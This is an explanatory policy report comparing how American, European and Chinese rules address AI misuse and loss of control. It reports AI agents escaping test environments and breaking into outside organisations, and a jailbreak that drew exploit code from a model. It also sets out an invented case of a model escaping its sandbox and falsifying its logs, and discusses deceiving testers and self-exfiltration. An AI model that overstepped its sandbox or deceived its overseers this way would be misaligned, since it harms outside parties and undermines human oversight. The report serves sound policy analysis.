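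Compute thresholds can still be useful because a company knows roughly how much computation it will use before it starts training, while its model's capabilities can't be tested until there is something to test. The order also directed the Commerce Department to replace the interim numbers and keep the new ones up to date. Lowering the threshold to 10^25 would cover more of today's leading models, but also more and more ordinary ones as training methods improve, so the department would have had to keep adjusting it or add a test of what the models can do.

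### Screening of DNA orders

Some companies make DNA to order, mostly for ordinary research. Screening an order means checking who the customer is and whether the requested sequence could be dangerous. This check comes at a late stage of misuse, because even someone with excellent instructions from an AI model still needs biological material.

Gene synthesis screening is older than the worry about AI. The Department of Health and Human Services issued the first comprehensive federal guidance on it in 2010, according to *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Executive Order 14110 gave screening a new justification, and when the White House science office published the resulting *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), it described the framework as a way to manage the risks of AI.

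*2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the federal office for health emergencies, explains that scientists with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic nucleic acids only from suppliers that followed the framework's rules. According to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, suppliers had to screen customers and sequences, keep records and report suspicious orders to the FBI.

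In May 2025, Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, this time as part of an order on the safety of biological research. Legis1, a site that follows Congress, reported that the framework was still unrevised in July 2026, almost a year after the deadline. In June 2026, life scientists, technologists and former White House officials had called for mandatory screening in an open letter, GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026).

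The replacement came on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late. According to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese science newspaper article based on coverage in *Science*, federally funded researchers must now buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from officially approved suppliers. The government will phase in the rules over 340 days. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress.

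Other experts whom 王 quotes see gaps in the policy. Suppliers have to screen only sequences of 50 base pairs (the units of DNA) or longer, and Kevin Esvelt of MIT thinks a determined attacker could exploit that limit. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that the policy covers only new benchtop machines, not the many already in laboratories, and that people can make dangerous pathogens without synthetic DNA. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has to make the system work without enough additional funding.

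The largest gap is that the policy covers only federal grantees, and someone planning an attack is unlikely to have a federal research grant. Esvelt hopes that suppliers will end up screening every customer, but the policy doesn't require it. *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, had already pointed out that funding conditions don't reach much of commercial synthesis, so Congress would have to authorise regulation. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* makes the same argument about the new policy and notes that draft legislation already exists.

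Biosecurity specialists had wanted nucleic acid synthesis screening for years before AI gave officials another argument for it. Screening also outlasted the order that connected it to AI, so concern about AI cannot be the only reason for it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes its momentum to bipartisan national security concerns, industry support and a series of biosecurity incidents. She also expects the policy to have effects abroad, because foreign suppliers who want American customers may adopt the American rules.

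### Government reports and tests

Executive Order 14110 also commissioned research into AI and biological risk. One result was a 2024 Department of Homeland Security report on AI and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. The department concluded that AI could, over time, make such attacks more accessible and more likely to succeed. It also warned that gaps in American rules on biological and chemical security could become more dangerous as AI spreads, raising the risk of both accidents and deliberate attacks. It recommended closer cooperation and shared guidelines for developers.

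Testing required more expertise, and the same order directed the Department of Energy to build tools to check whether AI models could produce nuclear, biological, chemical or infrastructure threats. NIST later signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic for access to major new models before and after release. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) now does much of this testing.

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 selects AI models for government review by their cyber capability. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agencies are to develop a classified benchmark of cyber capabilities, and a model that scores high enough becomes a "covered frontier model". Its developer can then give the government 30 days to examine it before other trusted partners receive it. Participation is voluntary. Earlier drafts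 gave the government 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026).

A capability test avoids the main weakness of the compute threshold, because a model trained with little compute can still qualify. But the benchmark is secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether it measures the right thing. The Congressional Research Service adds that the scheme could miss important models if developers decline to take part or officials define the category too narrowly.

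### The restrictions on Mythos and Fable

The government's most forceful action against misuse came ten days after that order and took a different legal route. In April 2026 Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking ability. It gave about 50 organisations access so they could repair their own software. The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies* reports that in testing, the model found thousands of previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser, and was the first to complete a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network. A small group of unauthorised users gained access to the model on the day it was announced.

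Officials wanted to use Anthropic's Mythos model but also feared it. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after they failed to agree on whether the military could use Claude for autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported that the White House was nevertheless discussing how federal agencies could use Mythos, and the NSA soon had access. When Anthropic proposed giving access to about 70 more organisations, the White House objected. It cited possible misuse, but it also had a concern unrelated to public safety, which was that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many customers without slowing the government's own work.

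On 9 June Anthropic released two successors built on the same model. Fable 5 was for general use, and its safeguards sent requests about cybersecurity and biology to a weaker model, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected partners.

Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using both models, including its foreign employees and foreigners living in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably tell its users' nationalities, so it switched the models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, called the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

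The letter cited national security but gave no details of the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The explanation came from people outside the department. David Sacks, by then the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, and that it enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also said that officials had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model and that the company had refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) sets out this account alongside Anthropic's reply that the jailbreak was narrow and had revealed only minor flaws.

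The legal basis for the restriction was unclear, as was the danger. Commerce used an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for a particular export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the letter cited a rule on military-intelligence uses in a limited set of countries, including Russia and China, yet restricted nearly all foreigners and did not identify the military uses of concern. The letter also cited a statute that allows interim controls on emerging technology.

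Even if Commerce may control the model, using it may not count as exporting it. Someone who uses Fable sends a question, receives an answer, and never sees the weights or the code. The department has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service that export rules don't cover. The government could argue that a foreign company can collect a model's answers in bulk and train its own model on them, but the Harvard Law Review essay finds this a considerable stretch. Rozenshtein is more sympathetic, and thinks the rules might at least cover answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack. He also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January to extend export law to remote access, which suggests that many members doubted that existing law was enough.

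The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but negotiations ended the dispute. On 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, let listed organisations use Mythos 5 again. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he referred in his letter to "diversion risks", the usual export-control term for goods ending up with the wrong people, and reserved the right to change the list at any time. He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day.

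Anthropic gave its own account in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Researchers at Amazon had found a way to make Fable identify software flaws and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refuses harmless requests more often. It also promised the government expanded early access to future models. According to Anthropic, CAISI had tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

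That last detail is hard to reconcile with the official defence of the order. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision rested on a risk evaluation, and he named CAISI as the part of the department that makes such assessments. If CAISI thought the original safeguards were so strong, the reason for withdrawing the model must have been something else, such as unpublished government evidence or distrust of the company. Rozenshtein reports that officials had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities, and that the defence secretary celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right about Anthropic. This is some evidence for a political motive, but Anthropic was not the only company under pressure, since OpenAI also faced government reviews that it called unsustainable.

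Critics objected mostly to the method. Kelley (2026) reports in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic’s AI model* that more than 30 people from industry and universities asked the government to restore the model, citing international competition and the need to repair vulnerable networks. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, blames the lack of a standard process for judging a model's risks, which leaves officials with emergency controls and private pressure. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair process that Congress has written into law.

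Kessler's testimony also makes the June review look less voluntary, because a developer that can lose its product overnight has a strong reason to take part. He said companies now know that his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the path in the president's order.

### Evidence that AI helps attackers

The most serious objection to all these measures is that little published evidence shows AI giving attackers much help. Researchers call this help "uplift", meaning what a person can do with an AI model beyond what they could do with a search engine and other ordinary tools.

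The best direct evidence on biological misuse is weak. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial in which 153 novices attempted harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in virus work. Some had AI models and the others had only the internet. About 5 per cent of the AI group and 7 per cent of the internet group completed the core tasks, not a meaningful difference. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but the trial was too small to rule out chance. It also used models from mid-2025, which are well behind those available now.

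The evidence on the other side is mostly about risks that nobody can rule out. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that a new model would help novices make biological weapons. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts about 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. The experts ranked weapons and cyberattacks among the five most severe. They thought that, even with practical countermeasures, this category had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, such as a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. But Saeri and colleagues stress that these figures summarise belief, and their category also includes autonomous weapons, so the survey can't show that chatbots make novices more dangerous.

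The evidence is stronger for cyberattacks, because researchers can safely let a model attack a simulated network and see whether it gets in. Mythos Preview succeeded in such a test. The research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in June 2026 and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was less sure how much the ability to find flaws had improved in practice. Simulated networks also lack the defenders who watch real ones.

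The Fable case is weak evidence of uplift. Anthropic gave the disputed exploit task to eight other models, including much less capable ones, and all eight could do it. Anthropic had a commercial interest in this result, but outsiders with access to the same models could check it. The result shows that the Amazon technique gave attackers little new, but not that Fable would be harmless without any safeguards. Defenders also lost a tool when the models went offline, so a complete estimate of uplift would have to subtract the attacks that the models help prevent.

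This uncertainty weakens the case for some measures more than others. DNA screening is useful against anyone who wants to make a pathogen, with or without AI, so there is still a case for it even if uplift turns out to be small. Withdrawing a model from hundreds of millions of users is much harder to justify unless that model adds something to what attackers can already get. The government has not published evidence that Fable added anything.

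### Which measures fit misuse

One can test whether a measure is specific to misuse by imagining that every user is honest and asking what purpose the measure would still serve.

| Measure | What remains if every user is honest |
|---|---|
| DNA screening | Very little, apart from stopping accidental orders or an AI system that places its own |
| Identity checks on foreign cloud customers | Almost nothing |
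| Restricting Fable and Mythos by nationality | Almost nothing |
| Tests for weapons knowledge and hacking skill | Some value, since an uncontrolled system could use both |
| Protection of model weights | Some value, since a stolen copy is outside its developer's control |
| Reports on training plans and red-team results | Most of their value |
| Government access before release | Most of its value, if testers look for more than hacking |

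The top three rows support the prediction that governments that name misuse as a risk will limit access and check customers. The lower rows provide weaker evidence, and Executive Order 14110 used the same reporting requirements to address both misuse and loss of control.

The danger of misuse influenced what officials tried to restrict, but their legal powers better explain the details, such as whom each policy covered. The Commerce Department restricted only foreigners because export law is about foreigners, even though a jailbroken model is just as useful to a criminal in Ohio as to one abroad. Americans lost access only because Anthropic couldn't separate them from its foreign users. The DNA policy covers people with federal grants because the president can attach conditions to grants, not because grant-holders are the most likely to commit terrorism.

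The definition of a dangerous model has also narrowed. The 2023 order would have covered a model that was good at deceiving its overseers even if it was poor at hacking. Under the 2026 order, such a model might never qualify for review, because the benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. A presidential memorandum signed three days later requires the AI systems that national security agencies adopt to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but it applies only to what the government buys. Models that companies sell to everyone else are left to the voluntary review.

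## Loss of control in European and American law

The US government now leaves loss of control mostly to a voluntary review, but the European Union and California have written it into binding law. Unlike misuse, loss of control has no long legal history, so drafters had to decide when a developer no longer controls a model, how much harm must follow before authorities get involved, and what the developer should do beforehand.

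### The EU AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. Most of it regulates particular uses of AI, such as sorting job applications, but one chapter covers general-purpose models. Companies that provide the most capable of these models have extra duties because their models could pose a "systemic risk". Such a risk must meet three conditions. First, it must be specific to "high-impact capabilities". *Recital 111*, part of the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Second, the risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, for example by harming public health, safety or fundamental rights. Third, it must be able to spread widely through the businesses that build on the model.

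This definition mentions the market but not control, because the EU based the Act mainly on its power to regulate its internal market. A lawyer applying the definition to an AI system that nobody could switch off would have to present the harm as an effect on that market.

The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training takes more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the general threshold in Executive Order 14110. Training the model in the earlier example, with one trillion parameters and ten trillion tokens, takes 6 × 10^25 operations, so the European rules cover it but the American order would not have.

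The chairs who led the drafting of the safety rules described below think the European threshold covers too many models. In a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online edition of those rules, they wrote that they had assumed only 5 to 15 companies would have the extra duties, but that estimates suggested hundreds of models would pass 10^25 within a few years. They asked the Commission to consider a new threshold, measures of capability, or a quick way for companies to contest the presumption. Raising the threshold tenfold would create the same problem as the American threshold, though, because some frontier models would then fall below it.

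Control appears in the Act's recitals, which explain the law but create no duties. The European Commission's *Recital 110* lists dangers that "international approaches" have identified, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", a phrase taken word for word from the Bletchley Declaration. It adds the more concrete risk of models "making copies of themselves" or "training other models". The recital names loss of control as a pathway by connecting these causes to major accidents and to chain reactions that could affect an entire city.

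The Act's operative duties are broad. As Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* and *Recital 115* set out, providers must test their models (including by attacking them), reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. A company could meet these duties in many ways, one of which the EU describes in a separate document.

### The Code of Practice

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* appeared in July 2025. Companies may follow it or comply with the AI Act in another way. Following the code gives the Commission's AI Office something definite to check, but it is not conclusive proof of compliance.

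The Code requires companies to assess every covered model for the four systemic risks it lists. One is loss of control, which it defines as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". Possible sources include deception, resistance to changes in the model's goals, power-seeking, self-replication, and models that create or improve other models on their own.

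This definition is much more useful than "issues of control" because an engineer can test whether a model resists shutdown. The word "reliably" also sets a high standard. A company that can shut its model down only nine times out of ten has arguably lost control under this definition, even if the one failure does no damage.

A signatory has to take the following steps:

1. Write a safety framework. The company sets measurable tiers for each of the four risks, including at least one that its model has not reached, and estimates when a future model will go beyond the highest tier reached so far. The AI Office receives an unredacted copy.
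2. Identify the risks. Besides the four, the company looks for other dangers to health, safety, rights and society, and writes scenarios for how each could come about.
3. Analyse them. The company tests the model and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. Independent evaluators also test it, unless it is about as safe as an existing model or the company cannot find anyone qualified.
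4. Decide whether to proceed. The company compares the results with its tiers and adds a safety margin. If the risk is not acceptable, it must add safeguards and assess the model again, and where necessary withhold, restrict or recall it.
5. Report on the model. By the time of release, the AI Office receives an explanation of why the company considers the risks acceptable and what would make that explanation fail. For its most capable models, the company generally updates this report every six months.
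6. Report incidents. The first report is due within two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death, and fifteen days for other serious harm. A breach includes "self-exfiltration", in which a model copies its own weights out of secure storage.

The fourth step is the strictest, since a company may continue development or release only if it has judged the risk acceptable. Most of the frameworks companies wrote after the Seoul summit were vaguer about when the companies would stop. But each company sets its own risk tiers, so the step's effect depends on whether the AI Office challenges a company that sets them too high.

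Most of the relevant companies have signed the Code, according to the European Commission. The first signatories, in August 2025, included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. It still has to comply with the Act.

### Enforcement since August 2026

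The duties on general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models and order corrective measures, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. It can also fine a company up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

The EU's simplification package, the AI Omnibus, did not change this date, so the rules on loss of control took effect on schedule while rules on more familiar harms were delayed. According to Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the package postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI to December 2027, and to August 2028 where the AI is part of a regulated product. The original proposal had made the delay depend on whether technical standards were ready, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office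 Actually Have?*

The Commission had a case to investigate almost immediately. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during testing. The European Commission's announcement, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, mentioned "AI acting outside human control" among the risks that had recently drawn public attention.

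The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The formal requests cover security, outside evaluation and the monitoring of how people use the models. One question is whether models run in environments they cannot break out of. In September a spokesman said the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The Commission does not appear to have fined anyone or recalled a model so far.

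The Commission may not have the power to act on the July incidents. The Act exempts research and testing that take place before a model reaches the market, and lawyers whom Constantin cites think this exemption covers the incidents. The Commission could argue that the exemption excludes testing in real-world conditions, and that an agent inside another company's servers is operating in those conditions. But the drafters probably wrote that exclusion with planned trials in mind rather than escapes.

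This dispute matters much more for loss of control than for misuse. Outsiders can rarely misuse a model before its developer gives them access, so a law against misuse loses little by exempting tests. However, a model can escape during a test. If the lawyers are right, the EU's detailed definition of loss of control does not apply during testing, one of the times when loss of control is most likely. Signatories of the Code have promised to manage risks over a model's whole life, including development, but it is unclear whether the AI Office could enforce that promise where the Act does not apply.

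Staffing is another limit. According to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, the unit that evaluates models had 36 people shortly before enforcement began. Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 staff to monitor companies. The Code's chairs had recommended 100 people for the safety unit alone.

### California's SB 53

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047. SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. An analysis for the California Assembly described its approach as "very light-touch", relying on transparency to hold developers accountable. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* called it the weaker sequel to the vetoed bill.

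The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. Operations used for later improvements count towards the total, so a model that takes 8 × 10^25 to train and another 3 × 10^25 to refine exceeds the threshold, at 1.1 × 10^26. A developer is "large", and has more duties, if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The computing threshold has the same weakness as the one in Biden's order. A developer whose leading model falls below it is only "encouraged" to report that model's incidents. California's Department of Technology must recommend by January 2027 whether to update the definition.

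The law's findings mention "loss of control" alongside hacking and biological attacks, and its definition of catastrophic risk turns this into a legal test. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must cause the harm in one of three ways:

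- by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- by carrying out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- by "evading the control of its frontier developer or user".

The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government and information that is already public in similar form. A fall in a company's share price does not count as property damage.

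The second route may not cover a cyberattack in which a criminal directs a model through each step, even if the attack causes $2 billion in damage, because the criminal is supervising the model. The same attack qualifies if the criminal leaves the model to work alone. The test for cyberattacks therefore depends partly on autonomy, although human-directed attacks can do just as much damage.

Large developers must publish a safety framework that covers these risks and comply with it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds, chooses safeguards, uses outside assessors and protects model weights. It must also cover the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of any assessment of the risks from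 this internal use.

SB 53 requires a company to follow its own framework, so a vague framework is easy to obey. The law also prohibits the company from making materially false statements about the framework, but it does not itself prohibit releasing a dangerous model. It protects employees responsible for assessing these risks if they report a serious danger to the authorities.

Developers have to report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

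- theft of, or other unauthorised access to, a model's weights that results in death or injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has become real;
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury;
- a model's use of deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

The developer must report an incident within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must also tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the penalty clause does not mention them.

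### An invented escape

Suppose a large developer is testing the programming skills of an unreleased model that it trained with 2 × 10^26 operations. The model finds a flaw in its test environment, breaks into a freight company's network and uses the company's servers for three days. The intrusion causes $40 million in damage and no injuries.

Under SB 53 the developer probably has nothing to report, even though most people would call this a loss of control. The damage is far below $1 billion, so no catastrophic risk has materialized. The clauses on loss of control and stolen weights both require death or injury, so the stolen weights clause would not apply even if the model had copied itself onto the freight company's servers.

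The remaining clause depends on deception. If the model altered its activity logs to hide the break-in from its developer, the incident may qualify, because the company was testing programming skills and not trying to provoke deception. The behaviour must also show a materially increased catastrophic risk, and the developer makes that judgement first. Small changes to the story change the result:

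| What happens | California | European Code |
|---|---|---|
| The model breaks in and hides nothing | No report | 5 days |
| It also falsifies its logs | 15 days, if this shows a materially increased catastrophic risk | 5 days |
| A freight worker is injured as a result | 15 days | 5 days |
| Workers are still in serious danger | 24 hours to a suitable authority, as well as the 15-day report | 5 days |
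| The damage exceeds $1 billion | 15 days | 5 days |

The European deadlines apply if the break-in is a serious cybersecurity breach and the Code covers an unreleased model. The second condition is in dispute in Brussels. If the attack seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, the European deadline would be two days.

California's narrow triggers are reasonable in that agents often exceed their instructions, and an emergency office that had to read about every case could miss the important ones. The state might also learn of the break-in later, from the company's summary of internal risks. But a harmless escape is useful evidence because it comes before anyone is hurt. From the public descriptions, the break-ins of July 2026 appear closest to the case in the first row of the table, so California's incident rules would probably not have covered them.

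### New York and Congress

Newsom presented SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes, and New York largely followed it. The state's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025, which would have prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amendments that dropped the prohibition and brought the act much closer to California's law.

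The agreed version is still stricter than SB 53 in some ways. Developers have 72 hours to report a safety incident, instead of 15 days, and fines rise to $3 million for repeat violations. New York also planned an oversight office within its Department of Financial Services. The law was to take effect on 1 January 2027. The shorter deadline helps only if an incident qualifies, and the invented escape probably would not, because the definitions largely follow California's. Both state laws could lose force if the federal government succeeds in overriding state rules on AI.

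In Congress, Republican Senator Josh Hawley and Democratic Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would require the Department of Energy to test advanced AI systems and assess the likelihood of several dangers, including loss of control. Developers could not deploy such systems without taking part, and violators would be fined at least $1 million a day. The bill is closer to licensing than anything in SB 53. It will lapse when the current session ends in early January 2027 unless both houses pass it first.

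### What legislators mean by loss of control

The Senate bill counts an AI system as out of control if, among other things, it "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming" or operates beyond its intended scope. Read literally, this wording covers a chatbot that answers in French after its user asked for English. SB 53 uses the phrase "loss of control" without defining it, so if an AI agent in a pharmacy ignores an instruction and a patient receives the wrong dose, California's attorney general could call that a loss of control while the developer calls it an ordinary malfunction.

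Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, found no shared definition of loss of control among lawmakers or researchers. Definitions differ on whether the AI must be more intelligent than humans or only sufficiently capable, and on whether they concern control or oversight. Even the two definitions that had the widest consultation disagree. The International AI Safety Report's definition requires that people have no clear path to regaining control, whereas the European Code's also covers losses that people can reverse.

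Stix and colleagues looked for a better definition in aviation, nuclear power and other industries, but the term varies there too. They then reviewed 130 works and extracted 12 concrete scenarios, which they compared by severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard the harm is to stop). From these they proposed three degrees:

- Deviation causes some harm or inconvenience but is relatively easy to contain.
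- Bounded loss of control causes great damage and is difficult, but possible, to contain.
- Strict loss of control is maximally severe and permanent, as in human extinction.

The hypothetical break-in would be a deviation. An incident that met California's thresholds might be a deviation or a bounded loss of control, depending on how hard it was to stop. These degrees would help legislators specify which events they mean, but the boundaries are rough. Stix and colleagues used economic impact as a proxy for both severity and persistence, on scales they call arbitrary, and left out the gradual loss of human influence over society. It is also unclear which degree would cover a permanent takeover that left most people alive.

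### One set of duties for every danger

These laws mostly impose the same duties whether the pathway is misuse or loss of control. CSET explains that the Code applies the same process to all four risks, and that a company repeats it until each risk is acceptable. Under SB 53, a company's framework covers help with nuclear weapons and escape from human control in the same way, because the law counts both as catastrophic risks.

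Within this common process, some measures are aimed mainly at loss of control and others at misuse. The Code lists AI models alongside disgruntled employees as possible "insider threats" and calls for companies to keep the models in sandboxes, isolated environments they should not be able to escape. Testers have to reduce the chance that a model deceives them, for instance by performing badly on purpose. California's deception clause and its rules on internal use fit loss of control better than misuse, since an unreleased model can resist its developer but most criminals cannot get access to it. For misuse, the Code suggests limiting access to vetted users and requires testers to match the skills of likely attackers.

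Supporters of common duties can point to *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), which surveyed 76 experts in fields from AI safety to discrimination about 27 possible measures. The experts thought many measures would reduce several risks. The three that stood out were incident reports with sharing of security information, pre-release outside audits, and pre-release risk assessments. The survey measured opinion, not results, but it suggests that separate regimes would repeat many of the same requirements.

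Common duties also work when the cause is still unknown. On the first day of a cyberattack, investigators may not know whether a criminal directed the model or the model acted alone. A law with a separate reporting channel for each pathway would force the company to guess, and the company might choose the channel with fewer requirements.

Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) argues that each degree of loss of control needs its own legal obligations, since treating them alike could lead governments to overreact to minor failures and underprepare for serious ones. A deviation may require only an incident report, while a bounded loss of control requires a rehearsed emergency plan.

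The same duty can also give less assurance against one danger than another. A company can test whether its filters stop questions about nerve agents, and it has little reason to think the model is hiding the answer. A test for loss of control is harder to trust because the model may detect that it is being tested. Stelling and colleagues found that the planned safeguards against loss of control are weaker too. Two sections of a report to the AI Office can therefore satisfy the same rule even though only one describes a working defence.

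The case for common duties seems strong for reporting and testing, which show what is happening, but weaker for prevention. Apollo recommends giving an AI system only the access and permissions it needs for its task, and deciding in advance which settings, such as power grids or AI research itself, are too sensitive for it. The Code's sandbox requirement is a step in this direction, but neither the Code nor SB 53 sets a general limit on what a company may let its AI agents do.

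## Loss of control in Chinese policy documents

Chinese officials have also warned that AI could escape human control, and they sometimes describe this as a threat to human survival. But these warnings appear in non-binding documents, while China's binding rules on AI mostly concern what people can read, watch and hear online.

Two Chinese words make these documents hard to compare with Western ones. *Anquan* means both safety and security (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*), so a document on "AI safety" may deal with hackers or political content as well as dangerous models. "Controllable" can mean that people are able to direct an AI system, but the common phrase "independent and controllable" means that China does not rely on foreign suppliers. A computer that is controllable in this second sense can still run a model that nobody can stop. A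 commentary in the online magazine China-US Focus uses the phrase in the second sense when it discusses what Anthropic's Mythos model means for China.

### From the 2017 plan to the first framework

The State Council, China's cabinet, called for "safe, reliable and controllable" AI in its New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan of July 2017. The plan is mainly about growth and aims to make China a leading world centre of AI innovation by 2030. The risks it lists include lost jobs, invasions of privacy and challenges to law, ethics and international norms. None of these requires a system that resists its operators, and the plan describes no pathway to catastrophe.

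In 2021, an expert committee under the Ministry of Science and Technology published ethical norms that introduced a right for people to halt an AI system at any time and said that AI should always remain under human control. President Xi Jinping repeated the call for human control to an international audience in his Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023.

In September 2024, TC260 published a fuller scenario in its *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)*. TC260 is the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards under the country's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC). The framework warned that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and try to "seize control from humans".

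This is far more dramatic than the Bletchley Declaration's "issues of control", but the document gives it little prominence. It is the last of 26 risks, and TC260 put it under ethics, after discrimination and changing attitudes to work and childbearing. The only technical remedy listed for uncontrollable AI, in a table at the back, is emergency controls on AI systems in government, critical infrastructure and other sensitive fields. These controls might help if a ministry's system went wrong, but they would do little about a model that had copied itself out of a laboratory.

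TC260 warned that AI could make it much easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, and use" nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The wording appears to be borrowed from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which used almost the same list of verbs a year earlier. TC260 recommended that developers keep sensitive weapons data out of their training sets and trace how customers use their systems. Both measures are well suited to addressing misuse.

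TC260 also proposed grading AI systems by function and use, and registering those whose "computing and reasoning capacities" passed a threshold. This registration requirement would resemble the American and European compute thresholds, but the committee did not specify a number.

### The second version

TC260 released a second version of the framework with China's computer emergency response centre in September 2025. The framework now says that a sudden "leap" in intelligence cannot be ruled out, and that AI might then gather resources, copy itself and compete with humanity for control. *Framework seeks to keep AI in line* (Jiang, 2025), an article in the state newspaper China Daily, quotes the passage. A new principle on preventing loss of control refers to risks that could "threaten the survival and development of humanity". The framework describes this pathway more fully than any summit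 declaration does.

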